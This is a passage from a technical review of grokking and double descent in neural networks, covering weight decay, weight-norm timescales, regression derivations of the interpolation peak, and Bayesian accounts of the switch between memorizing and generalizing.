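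| 2,554 | 20% | No generalization in 40,000 steps | Nanda and colleagues |
| 3,831 | 30% | Nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps | Nanda and colleagues |
| 7,661 or more | 60% or more | Generalization without a delay | Nanda and colleagues |

In one setup 2,000 pairs were enough, while in another 2,554 were too few. The network with 1,532 pairs would have counted as a failure if training had stopped at 40,000 steps. The measured critical dataset size therefore depends on the training procedure and the length of training, as well as on the task.

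Zhu and colleagues also produced grokking in networks that classified written reviews as positive or negative, by multiplying the starting weights by 10 and using weak weight decay. On IMDB movie reviews, test accuracy stayed at the chance level of 50 percent for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to 87 percent. The amount of training data had a much smoother effect than in arithmetic. Networks with too little data still reached about 67 percent, and on Yelp reviews, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5 percent. The critical amount of data also rose with the size of the model.

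The efficiency account implies that changes should be smoother for language. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp transition only if no circuits lie between the quickly learned, inefficient memorizing ones and the slowly learned, efficient generalizing ones. A network that classifies reviews can use many partial rules, such as the presence of the word "terrible," which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how long they take to learn.

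### How long the delay lasts

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time to generalize varies with the training settings. The experiment covered 384 combinations of width, learning rate, weight decay and data fraction, using networks with two hidden layers on addition mod 113 and division mod 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95 percent test accuracy within 150,000 steps. The number of steps they needed roughly followed

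t ∝ (data fraction)^−2.04 × (width)^−0.27 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

Doubling the data thus cuts the time by a factor of about four, and doubling the width by a factor of only 1.2. The formula accounts for 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of t. The width exponent is less certain than the others because it comes from only three widths.

The data fractions ran from 30 to 97 percent, well above the 12 to 16 percent at which Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking. Training time seems to rise much faster closer to the critical size. The formula predicts that going from 27 to 26 percent of the data would lengthen training by about 8 percent, but Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40 to 50 percent in this range on a different table. The efficiency account does not yet explain this steep rise.

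Weight decay also affected how many networks generalized at all. Nearly all did when λ was 1 or more, but fewer than 60 percent did when λ was 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorizing is a stable solution below a critical λ. Nanda and colleagues saw something similar on addition mod 53, where networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5.

Both results seem to conflict with the finding that weight decay does not affect n_crit, but they may reflect limited training time. By the formula above, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 makes a network take 4.4 times as long, which would push many slower runs past 150,000 steps. Ungrokking avoids much of this problem because the networks have already learned the generalizing circuit.

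### Grokking without weight decay

Networks that grok without weight decay are the hardest for the efficiency account to explain. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run that took nearly a million steps. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, but some networks trained on a large share of the table generalized without it.

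By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without regularization, a penalty or other constraint that discourages complicated solutions. Without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests the addition circuit never formed. Weight decay therefore seems to help build the circuit in these networks as well as remove the memorized answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also produced grokking.

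Rounding errors may explain part of the disagreement. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) studied dataset sizes close to the point where networks stop grokking without regularization. At these sizes, some networks began to generalize and then abruptly stopped. As a network's scores become more extreme, the probability of the right answer gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the example no longer changes the weights. Once this happens to many examples, training stalls. A failure to grok without weight decay may therefore come from rounding rather than from the lack of a penalty on large weights.

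Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay, but they do not accept that it is wrong. They suggest that some other effect also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay gets weaker, but would still occur without it.

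One candidate they mention is a bias in gradient descent, the basic training method. In classification, gradient descent tends to widen the gap between the right answer's score and the other scores, relative to the size of the weights. This is close to their definition of efficiency, so the reply is plausible, but they did not measure the effect in their own networks.

Sudden spikes in the loss, known as slingshots, may also substitute for weight decay. They often accompany grokking in networks trained without it. Grokking does not always require them, however, because many of the one-layer networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without any spikes.

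### Does the size of the weights set the pace?

Weak weight decay takes a long time to shrink the weights, which may be a simpler explanation for the delay itself. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak weight decay has two stages. The weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a solution that fits the training data. After a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, they start to drift slowly through the set of equally good solutions toward smaller weights.

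Suppose, for example, that a network with two weights, u and v, outputs uvx and has to learn y = x. Any weights with uv = 1 fit perfectly. If training first reaches u = 4 and v = 0.25, the sum of their squares is about 16. Weight decay then moves the weights toward u = v = 1, where the sum is 2. The difference u² − v² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), so halving λ doubles the time this move takes.

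In this example the output stays the same throughout, so the smaller weights do not improve predictions on new inputs. The theorem does not guarantee a lower test error either. Boursier and colleagues rely on the separate observation that smaller weights often accompany better generalization, and they show in several regression experiments that the test error does fall during the drift.

The theorem also requires the weights to stay bounded when there is no weight decay. This excludes classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, because the scores and weights keep growing once it fits the data. The arithmetic experiments use such tasks, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Grokking can occur without weight decay in classification, though later and less sharply, but Boursier and colleagues know of no regression task in which it does.

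Their discussion of earlier work describes a related explanation based on the starting weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit its data while its internal features hardly change, and learns useful features only later. This is consistent with the review experiments, in which Zhu and colleagues enlarged the starting weights to produce grokking. Varma and colleagues expect a different cause in arithmetic, where networks grok from ordinary starting weights.

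In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of weight size by controlling it directly in two-layer networks trained on addition mod 59. In ordinary training, the networks generalized when the total size of their weights, ‖θ‖, had fallen to about 55. This value looked like a threshold that the networks had to cross, because it changed by only 1 to 2 percent with the amount of data.

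The experimenters then let networks memorize and held ‖θ‖ fixed afterward by rescaling all the weights after every step. The networks generalized at every value tested, so there was no threshold, but the delay depended strongly on the value. Networks held at 0.85 times the usual size took a median of 1,492 steps to generalize, compared with 4,077 at the usual size, 13,426 at 1.15 times and 27,925 at 1.3 times. Over most of this range, the time grew exponentially, roughly tripling with each increase of 0.15 times the usual size.

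The efficiency account needs only a small change to fit this result. The total size of the weights must be limited, but it does not have to fall, because a network can lower its loss at a fixed total by moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. Larger weights may slow this process because they make the scores more extreme, which leaves less training loss to drive further changes.

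Truong and colleagues found the same exponential pattern in a network with attention layers, but only after they removed the layers that rescale its internal signals. With these layers in place, the size of most weights has little effect on the output, and holding that size fixed changed the delay only slightly. The pattern also held only partly on sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on whether a few hidden input bits sum to an odd or even number.

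### Other penalties and linear models

Grokking can also come from favoring kinds of simplicity other than small weights. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained models on addition mod 97 and replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and favors solutions with many zero weights. Another was the nuclear norm, which favors weight matrices made up of a few independent patterns. Both produced grokking, and the delay grew as the penalty or the learning rate got smaller. In theory, the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength).

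With the ℓ1 penalty, ‖θ‖ increased even as the networks generalized. A linear model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the true rule is y = x₂, with weights (0, 1), and the only training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 2. Many pairs of weights fit this example. Gradient descent from zero first reaches (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest ‖θ‖, but this solution gives wrong answers for other inputs. A weak ℓ1 penalty then slowly moves the weights toward (0, 1), because this lowers the sum of their absolute values from 1.2 to 1. The model now has the right rule, but ‖θ‖ has risen from 0.89 to 1.

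Notsawo and colleagues found the same sequence in larger linear models that had to recover a rule with few nonzero weights. With enough examples, models trained with a weak ℓ1 penalty generalized late, while those trained with ordinary weight decay never found the right rule, whatever the size of their starting weights. Deeper linear models found such rules without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent in these models already favors solutions with few nonzero weights. This is direct evidence for the kind of built-in bias that Varma and colleagues' reply on weight decay depends on, although it comes from much simpler models.

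The results for ℓ1 penalties on arithmetic are mixed. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with this penalty on addition mod 113. They suggest that the penalty pushes a network to use few neurons, while the addition circuit spreads its computation over many. Their penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 100 may also have been too high, since the theory of Notsawo and colleagues covers only weak penalties. Together, the experiments suggest that training must favor some property of the right solution, and that small weights are only one such property.

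### Noise-driven escape

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose a mechanism that does not involve memorizing. They studied a three-layer linear network with 170 weights that had to learn two features of its data. Weight decay can leave such a network stuck with only one feature, even though learning both would give a lower total loss. This happens because a feature with zero strength has to become fairly strong before the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty.

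The network can escape through chance. If each training step uses a random batch of examples, the weight changes contain noise, and an unusual run of changes can carry the network over the barrier. By analogy with the physics of heated particles, the average escape time τ should follow

log τ = constant + c × (batch size / learning rate)

where c reflects the height of the barrier. Measured escape times fitted this relation closely. A network that started in the trap took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the second feature, compared with about 10 for a network with random starting weights.

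Ersoy and Wiesner trained a trapped network on only 25 examples to reproduce the gap between training and test error. The training error leveled off below the test error, which fell sharply after about 1,500 passes. The network could not have memorized its examples, because the data contained random noise that a linear rule cannot fit. Test error can therefore improve suddenly after a long delay without the network memorizing its examples.

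However, the experimenters deliberately started these networks in a trap, and the randomly started network in the larger-data experiment did not fall into one. It is also unclear how much of this applies to the arithmetic experiments. Nanda and colleagues, Varma and colleagues, and Kataria used all the training examples at every step, which removes the batch noise that drives the escape, yet their networks still grokked.

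## Double descent and its proposed link to grokking

In Power and colleagues' division run, the loss on held-out cells rose until about step 100,000 and then fell. Test error in double descent also rises and then falls, and Davies and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking and double descent are instances of the same phenomenon. In linear regression, however, the double-descent peak has an exact mathematical explanation, which is that a model with just enough parameters to fit its training data amplifies the noise in that data. This happens without any competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, so similar curves are not enough to show a common cause.

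### Model size, training time and dataset size

Statisticians long expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters, falling as the model captures more real patterns in the data and then rising as it also fits accidental ones. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed that test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again, often below the lowest point of the U.

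One experiment fitted models to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model computed random wave-shaped functions of the image, called features, and learned only a weight for each one. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the model could not classify new digits. Two-layer networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, produced similar curves.

Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by a simplicity bias. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit the training data, and a larger model has more such solutions, including some with smaller weights. When they fitted curves to ten points, raising the number of features from 40 to 4,000 cut the size of the weights (scaled for the number of features) from about 695 to 159 and made the curve smoother.

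In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found double descent in standard deep networks as they varied model size, training time and the number of training examples. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after giving up to 20 percent of the training images wrong labels. In large networks, test error fell, rose near the point where the network fitted its training data, and fell again as training continued. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, test error followed the ordinary U, so stopping training early worked best. Adding examples moved the peak in test error toward larger models, so some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

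To combine the three axes, Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. A larger network or a longer run raises this number. They hypothesize that such changes reduce test error unless the effective complexity is close to the number of training examples, n, where they can increase it. The hypothesis predicts where the peak occurs, but not how wide the critical range is or why the error rises there. For an explanation, they point to linear models, where the same peak occurs.

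### Deriving the peak in linear regression

Suppose the true rule is y = w·x + noise, where w is a list of p coefficients, the inputs are standard normal, and the noise has variance σ². A model with p parameters estimates w from n examples. If n is smaller than p, infinitely many estimates fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm (length). Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) calculated the expected error of this minimum-norm estimate for any n and p in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

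Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and ε the list of noise values. The estimate is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Substituting y = Xw + ε splits the error ŵ − w into two orthogonal parts. The first is the part of w outside the span of the training inputs. The inputs span n of the p dimensions, so its expected squared length is ‖w‖²(1 − n/p). The second part, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, comes from the noise, and its expected squared length is σ² times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

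Each diagonal entry equals 1/D², where D is the distance from one training input to the space that the other n − 1 inputs span. D² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and for such a sum the average of 1/D² is 1/(p − n − 1). Adding up the n entries gives the noise error:

σ²n / (p − n − 1) when n is at most p − 2

σ²p / (n − p − 1) when n is at least p + 2

The same argument, with examples and parameters exchanged, gives the formula for larger n. In that range the inputs cover every direction, so the model misses no part of w. When n and p differ by at most one, the expected error is infinite because distances close to zero are too common.

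The table works this out for p = 100.

| Examples (n) | Missed signal, for ‖w‖² = 1 | Amplified noise, for σ² = 1 | Total error, for σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 98 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 0 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

With little noise, the total falls, rises and falls again as n grows. With σ² = 1, the growing noise term cancels the benefit of the first examples, so there is no first descent.

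The amplification comes from inputs that are nearly parallel. Take p = 2 and the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and let noise add 0.1 to the second output. The model must still fit the first output, so it cannot change its first coefficient and has to raise the second by 1, ten times the noise. Now add a third coordinate to make the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1). The smallest change that fits the same noise raises the third coefficient by about 0.1 and barely affects the others. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* explains that, in general, when n is close to p, a new input lies almost entirely in the space spanned by earlier inputs, so the model has to fit its noise using the small part outside that space.

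At this peak, n = p and only one set of coefficients fits the data. The peak therefore does not come from competition between two circuits, which would require at least two ways of fitting the data. The preference for small weights matters when n is below p, where it selects one of many perfect fits.

The peak along model size has the same cause, but here the noise can also come from relevant features that the model leaves out, because they still affect the outputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu studied a model that uses p features chosen at random from 100 relevant ones. With n = 40, ‖w‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives an expected squared prediction error of 1.04 with no features, about 26 with 38 features and 0.67 with all 100. The peak would remain large even if the labels had no noise. These results depend on choosing features at random, however. If the model adds the most useful features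 first, the best size is below n.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) found that a small ridge penalty, which acts like weight decay, removes the double descent peak.

### Noise in neural networks

The regression account implies that peaks in neural networks should grow with label noise. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) tested this with networks that distinguish handwritten threes from fives. Test error fell steadily as the networks got wider when the labels were correct, but showed double descent with 20 percent label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues also found the strongest peaks with noisy labels, but saw one on CIFAR-100 without adding any noise. The regression account allows for this, because whatever a network cannot represent can act as noise, like the omitted features. Random starting weights matter too.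 In a model with random nonlinear features, *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) traced one peak to label noise alone and another partly to the random features.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The test loss still peaked near the interpolation threshold, at an average of 8.66 for individual networks. Giving all ten labels equal probability would have produced a loss of 2.30, so the networks were assigning high probability to wrong labels. No circuit can predict random labels on new images, so this peak cannot be the point where a generalizing circuit replaces a memorizing one.

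They also averaged the predictions of many networks sampled with a noisy form of training. This average approximates a Bayesian predictor, which weights every possible set of network parameters by its fit to the data and its prior plausibility. Its loss near the peak was 2.30. Averaging networks from ordinary training worked less well. With 20 percent label noise, combining at least 32 of them removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak, but with random labels the loss still rose when they combined 16. The peak therefore depends heavily on using a single fitted network, though simple averaging does not always remove it.

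### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies and colleagues start from training time instead. They treat a network as a collection of patterns, meaning different ways of classifying inputs. At step t, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

qᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−sᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that levels off at γᵢ. The pattern reaches half its maximum at step bᵢ, and sᵢ sets how quickly it develops. Training accuracy is the probability that at least one pattern succeeds, 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ).

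Each pattern also has a generalization score gᵢ between 0 and 1. If several patterns classify an example correctly, the model averages their scores to calculate test accuracy. If one of them is a "preferred" pattern, only its score counts. The preference represents a simplicity bias or any other tendency of training to favor one kind of solution.

Davies and colleagues use three types of pattern. A heuristic develops first and generalizes well. An overfitting pattern follows and generalizes poorly. A slow-generalizing pattern comes last, generalizes well and is preferred. They get from double descent to grokking by changing only the maximum γ of the heuristic and of the slow pattern.

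For example, suppose the heuristic and the slow pattern each have g = 1, and the overfitting pattern has g = 0 and γ = 1.

| Resulting curve | γ of the heuristic | γ of the slow pattern | Test accuracy after the heuristic | After overfitting | After the slow pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | 0.7 | 0.6 | 70% | 35% | 74% |
| Grokking | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Overfitting halves the accuracy because two patterns, with scores of 1 and 0, now share the examples that the heuristic used to handle alone.

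Grokking networks seem to learn a heuristic. Davies and colleagues found that networks trained on division mod 97 quickly learn that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raises test accuracy above chance. The rule covers only about 1 percent of the table, so the effect is easy to miss. Accuracy on the other held-out cells then falls below chance as the network memorizes.

They also claim that making a network larger acts like training it for longer, in that patterns develop in the same order. If so, grokking should also occur as model size increases. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division mod 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell slightly, rose sharply around the width at which networks fitted the training data, and then fell again. In the first demonstration of model-wise grokking, test accuracy rose only at larger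 widths than training accuracy did.

### How well the pattern model explains the two phenomena

The successful prediction supports treating size and time alike, but it provides little evidence about the sigmoid model, which has no variable for size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* predicts the same result differently, by deriving a peak along model size from how memorizing capacity and n_crit change with size. Training time may also contribute. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, and Kataria found that wider networks tend to generalize sooner, so some of the narrow ones might have generalized with more training.

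The model is also very flexible. Each pattern has four adjustable numbers, γ, s, b and g, which makes twelve for three patterns, plus the choice of the preferred one. If the slow pattern develops before the overfitting one, the delay disappears. If the overfitting pattern is preferred, the network generalizes and then permanently loses the ability, as in transient generalization. The model can therefore fit opposite outcomes, depending on an assumption about preference that it does not explain. For grokking, the efficiency account gives a reason for the preference and predicts when it reverses.

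Another weakness, which Davies and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model classifies an example differently depending on whether it is in the training set or the test set. A real network's answer depends only on its weights and the input.

The pattern model omits n, p and σ², which determine the peak in the regression derivation, so it cannot predict where the peak falls, how high it is or what removes it. The regression peak appears in the solution after training has finished, so differences in learning speed cannot cause it. Those differences can explain, at most, double descent over training time.

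The evidence for that version is better. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, show that a model's test error can be the sum of two U-shaped curves with low points at different times, and that this sum can descend twice. Suppose a model learns two features, and r is the share of a feature it has not yet learned. Each feature adds r² + 0.5(1 − r)² to the test error, where the second term is fitted noise. Each contribution starts at 1, falls to 0.33 and then rises to 0.5. If the model learns one feature 100 times as fast as the other, the total falls from 2 to 1.3, rises to 1.4, falls to 0.83 and rises to 1. If it learns both at the same speed, the total follows a single U. Heckel and Yilmaz eliminated double descent in networks by adjusting the learning speeds of different layers. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, also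 derived double descent over time from different learning speeds, using a linear model.

Noise is still essential here, because without the term 0.5(1 − r)², the error of each feature and the total error fall steadily, whatever the speeds. Grokking does not require label noise, since it occurs on the division table, where every answer is correct.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared grokking and double descent over training time by dividing networks into an encoder, which turns inputs into internal features, and a readout, the final layer, which turns those features into answers. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, the features improved gradually throughout training, including before test accuracy rose. Meanwhile, the readout favored the training examples.

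In the double-descent network, which learned from noisy labels, the features got worse while test accuracy fell. During the recovery, the changes to the readout followed the noisy labels more closely than the correct ones. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, both the double descent and these problems disappeared. They still describe grokking and double descent as an imbalance between encoder and readout, though they studied only one example of double descent. But the imbalance took a different form in each, which fits the pattern model's general idea of different speeds better than its claim that the two share the same underlying dynamics.

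The two recoveries also differ in what happens to memorized answers. In the grokking networks that Nanda and colleagues examined, test accuracy rose as weight decay removed the memorizing part, leaving a different solution in its place. By contrast, a model beyond the double-descent peak still fits every noisy label. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* reports that all minimum-norm models that fit their data perfectly store the same amount of information, but the influence of that information on new predictions shrinks, so memorizing does less harm.

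Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the pattern model. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), which proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, describes the shared-pattern account as a hypothesis. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) finds no consensus on the mechanism of double descent in noisy data.

### Two transitions in one solvable model

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a model that has both a double-descent peak and a change from memorizing to generalizing as tasks are added. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a task is a list of coefficients w, here with d numbers, and each sequence contains L examples of one task followed by a new input x. The model is a simplified form of the attention used in transformers. It first makes a rough estimate of the task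 from the context:

v = (d/L) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Apart from one minor term, its prediction is then xᵀΓv, where Γ is a matrix of d² weights. With a long context and little noise, v is close to w, and the ideal Γ leaves v unchanged. Training adjusts only Γ, and the prediction is linear in Γ, so training amounts to a linear regression with d² parameters and one example per training sequence.

Let N be the number of training sequences. Lu and colleagues calculate the error for very large d while keeping three ratios fixed:

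α = L/d, κ = M/d, τ = N/d²

If d = 100, setting each ratio to 1 means 100 examples per context, 100 tasks and 10,000 sequences. The ratios are scaled this way because it takes about d examples to estimate one task, about d tasks to see how tasks vary in every direction, and about d² sequences to determine d² weights.

As N grows, the error on both training tasks and new tasks peaks at τ = 1, where sequences and weights are equal in number. Without a ridge penalty, the theoretical peak is infinite. With unlimited tasks and very long contexts, the error on new tasks is

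1 − τ + σ²/(1 − τ) when τ < 1

σ²τ/(τ − 1) when τ > 1

These are the earlier regression formulas for large n and p, with N replacing n, d² replacing p, and the unavoidable noise σ² in the test outputs added. For σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.20 at τ = 0.9, 1.01 at τ = 0.99 and 0.11 at τ = 1.1. A stronger penalty lowers the peak, as in ordinary regression.

The change in κ is separate. Lu and colleagues measure it with g_task, the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. g_task is zero for the generalizing predictor, ridge regression, which uses only the context. For the trained model with very long contexts, many more sequences than weights and little noise, g_task is about 1 − κ when κ is below 1, and zero when κ is above 1. With d = 100, g_task is about 0.5 for 50 tasks and 0.1 for 90. With shorter contexts, the change is smoother, and g_task shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/κ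 when there are many tasks.

For dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, g_task falls far more slowly, and the number of tasks needed to make it small grows exponentially with d. The trained model stops behaving like a memorizer with far fewer tasks.

However, this model memorizes only the directions in which its training tasks vary, and cannot store a list of individual tasks. Suppose d = 2, the context is long and almost free of noise, and the only training task is (1, 0). The model learns to use the first coordinate of v and ignore the second. It then handles the new task (3, 0) correctly but treats (0, 1) as if all its coefficients were zero, whereas dMMSE would answer (1, 0) in both cases. If the training data also include the task (0, 1), the model can solve every task in the plane, while dMMSE still has only two tasks to combine.

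The transition occurs at κ = 1 because that is where the training tasks first span all d directions. Below it, M random tasks span only M directions, so on average a share 1 − κ of a new task lies outside them. The model cannot represent dMMSE, so the transition does not show why a network that could store its tasks would generalize instead.

Transformers can store individual tasks, and their thresholds can be much higher than the κ = 1 that the theory predicts. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds that grow in proportion to d, as in the theory, but lie near κ = 2,000. In 8 dimensions, their network still closely matched dMMSE when trained on 64 tasks, or κ = 8.

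Lu and colleagues got a different result when they trained nonlinear transformers on fixed sets of sequences, with g_task coming close to zero even before κ reached 1. They used far less training data than Raventós and colleagues, and they looked for a small gap in error rather than asking which way additional data would move a network. The double-descent prediction held up better. Across four designs, the number of sequences at the interpolation threshold grew as d to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2.

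The two transitions are separate in the theory, since the peak at τ = 1 appears even with unlimited tasks and the change at κ = 1 appears even with unlimited sequences. In the long-context limit, removing the output noise eliminates the peak but leaves g_task at 1 − κ. Lu and colleagues also do not expect double descent when every training sequence is new, yet Raventós and colleagues found their task-count threshold under those conditions.

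A common cause would therefore have to be quite abstract. Both transitions occur when the data cover all the relevant directions, which are the d² directions of the weights in one case and the d directions of the tasks in the other. The two transitions can also interact. With very long contexts, no penalty and fewer sequences than weights, the error on new tasks stays finite only if κ is greater than τ. But the first transition produces a peak because of noise, while the second closes a gap that exists even without noise. Neither explains grokking, because the theory calculates the final weights directly and has no training time over which generalization could be delayed.

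## Trading fit against simplicity during training

A theory that calculates only the final weights cannot explain why a network moves from one solution to another during training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain these moves in the task experiments by a tradeoff between how well a solution fits the training data and how simple it is. Simplicity matters most early on, when the network has trained on little data, and fit matters more later. Their formula, with three fitted parameters, closely reproduces how transformers behave at different task counts M and training times t. This result is the strongest case for simplicity as a common cause. Applied to grokking, the same reasoning correctly implies a critical dataset size but predicts the wrong order of events.

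### A prior for simplicity

The formula treats training as Bayesian inference about two candidates, the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. Before training, the simpler candidate has the higher probability. Each training sequence then shifts the odds toward the candidate that predicts it better. On a logarithmic scale these shifts add up, so the log-odds of memorizing over generalizing are

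η(t, M) = γ t^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔK(M)^β

The probability of memorizing is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), so memorizing is more likely than not when η is positive. The predicted output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

The loss gap ΔL(M) (L here means loss, not context length) is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The gap is positive at every finite M and shrinks as M grows.

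The factor γ t^(1−α) is the amount of evidence the network has absorbed after t steps. An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of every sequence, so its evidence would grow in proportion to t. Networks learn less from each further step, and their loss typically exceeds its final value by A/t^α, where A is a constant. Wurgaft and colleagues add up this excess loss over all the steps and divide it by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update. The result grows as t^(1−α), and γ combines the factors treated as constant. One of these, the predictor's own loss, changes with M, so a fixed γ is an approximation.

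ΔK(M)^β is shorthand for log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors in bits. If β were 1, each additional bit of complexity would halve a predictor's starting probability.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. No general method can compute it, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated an upper limit by compression. They wrote each predictor as a short Python program, removed comments and extra spaces, and bundled the code with any tables of numbers it uses. They then compressed each bundle with four standard programs and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's bundle grows with M because it includes a table of all M tasks, which the generalizing predictor doesn't use.

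A table of 4,096 tasks with eight 32-bit numbers each takes about a million bits, and random numbers barely compress. With β = 1, the penalty would be too large for any realistic amount of training to overcome. A β of 0.3, for example, would reduce the million bits to about 64. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β from the formula, it penalized complexity far more than the networks did. When they removed α, the predicted switch to memorizing came much too fast.

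### A worked example

Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so evidence grows as the square root of t. With a loss gap of 0.1 and a complexity term of 10, the two terms balance when 0.1 × √t = 10, at step 10,000. Now suppose adding tasks halves the loss gap to 0.05 and doubles the complexity term to 20. The terms then balance when 0.05 × √t = 20, at step 160,000. The table gives the log-odds and the probability of memorizing in both cases.

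| Step (t) | Fewer tasks: log-odds | Probability of memorizing | More tasks: log-odds | Probability of memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% | −17.5 | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% | −15 | Almost 0 |
| 14,400 | 2 | 88% | −14 | Almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 21.6 | Almost 100% | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 160,000 | 30 | Almost 100% | 0 | 50% |

An experimenter who stops both runs at step 100,000 finds that the network with fewer tasks memorizes and the one with more tasks generalizes. That is a task-count threshold. An experimenter who follows the first network throughout sees it resemble the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one, which is transient generalization. In general, the switch comes at

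t* = [ΔK(M)^β / (γ ΔL(M))]^(1/(1−α))

As M grows, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so t* increases faster than M. On this account, longer training raises the threshold number of tasks.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings, using transformers trained with M between 4 and 4,096, usually for 100,000 steps. One setting was the linear regression problem that Raventós and colleagues used, with slightly different noise.

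In the "balls and urns" setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of colored balls, and the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn. The memorizing predictor compares the colors drawn so far with the M urns from training. The generalizing predictor counts how often each color has appeared and adds one to each count. If 6 of the first 10 balls are red and there are eight colors, it gives red a probability of 7/18, or 39 percent.

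In the classification setting, a sequence contains noisy versions of labeled items and ends with another noisy version of one of them, which the network must label. The memorizing predictor retrieves the label from its stored items without using the context, while the generalizing predictor copies the label from similar items in the context. Here M is the number of labeled items, so it is more like the number of characters in the Omniglot experiments than a number of tasks.

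To place a network between the two predictors, the experimenters calculated its relative distance,

½ + (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / (2 × distance between the predictors)

which is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. They made 72 maps of this quantity over t and M, varying the context length, the number of dimensions and the network's width. Each map covered 11 training runs and had its own α, β and γ. The experimenters fitted these to the networks' predictions at 80 percent of the combinations of t and M and kept the rest for testing.

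| Setting | Average match with the networks' predictions | Correlation between predicted probability of memorizing and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

This is a strong result for three free parameters, especially since the experimenters calculated the loss gap and the complexities separately and did not fit the relative distances. Fitting a separate mixture at every combination of t and M would have required more than 900 parameters for many of the maps.

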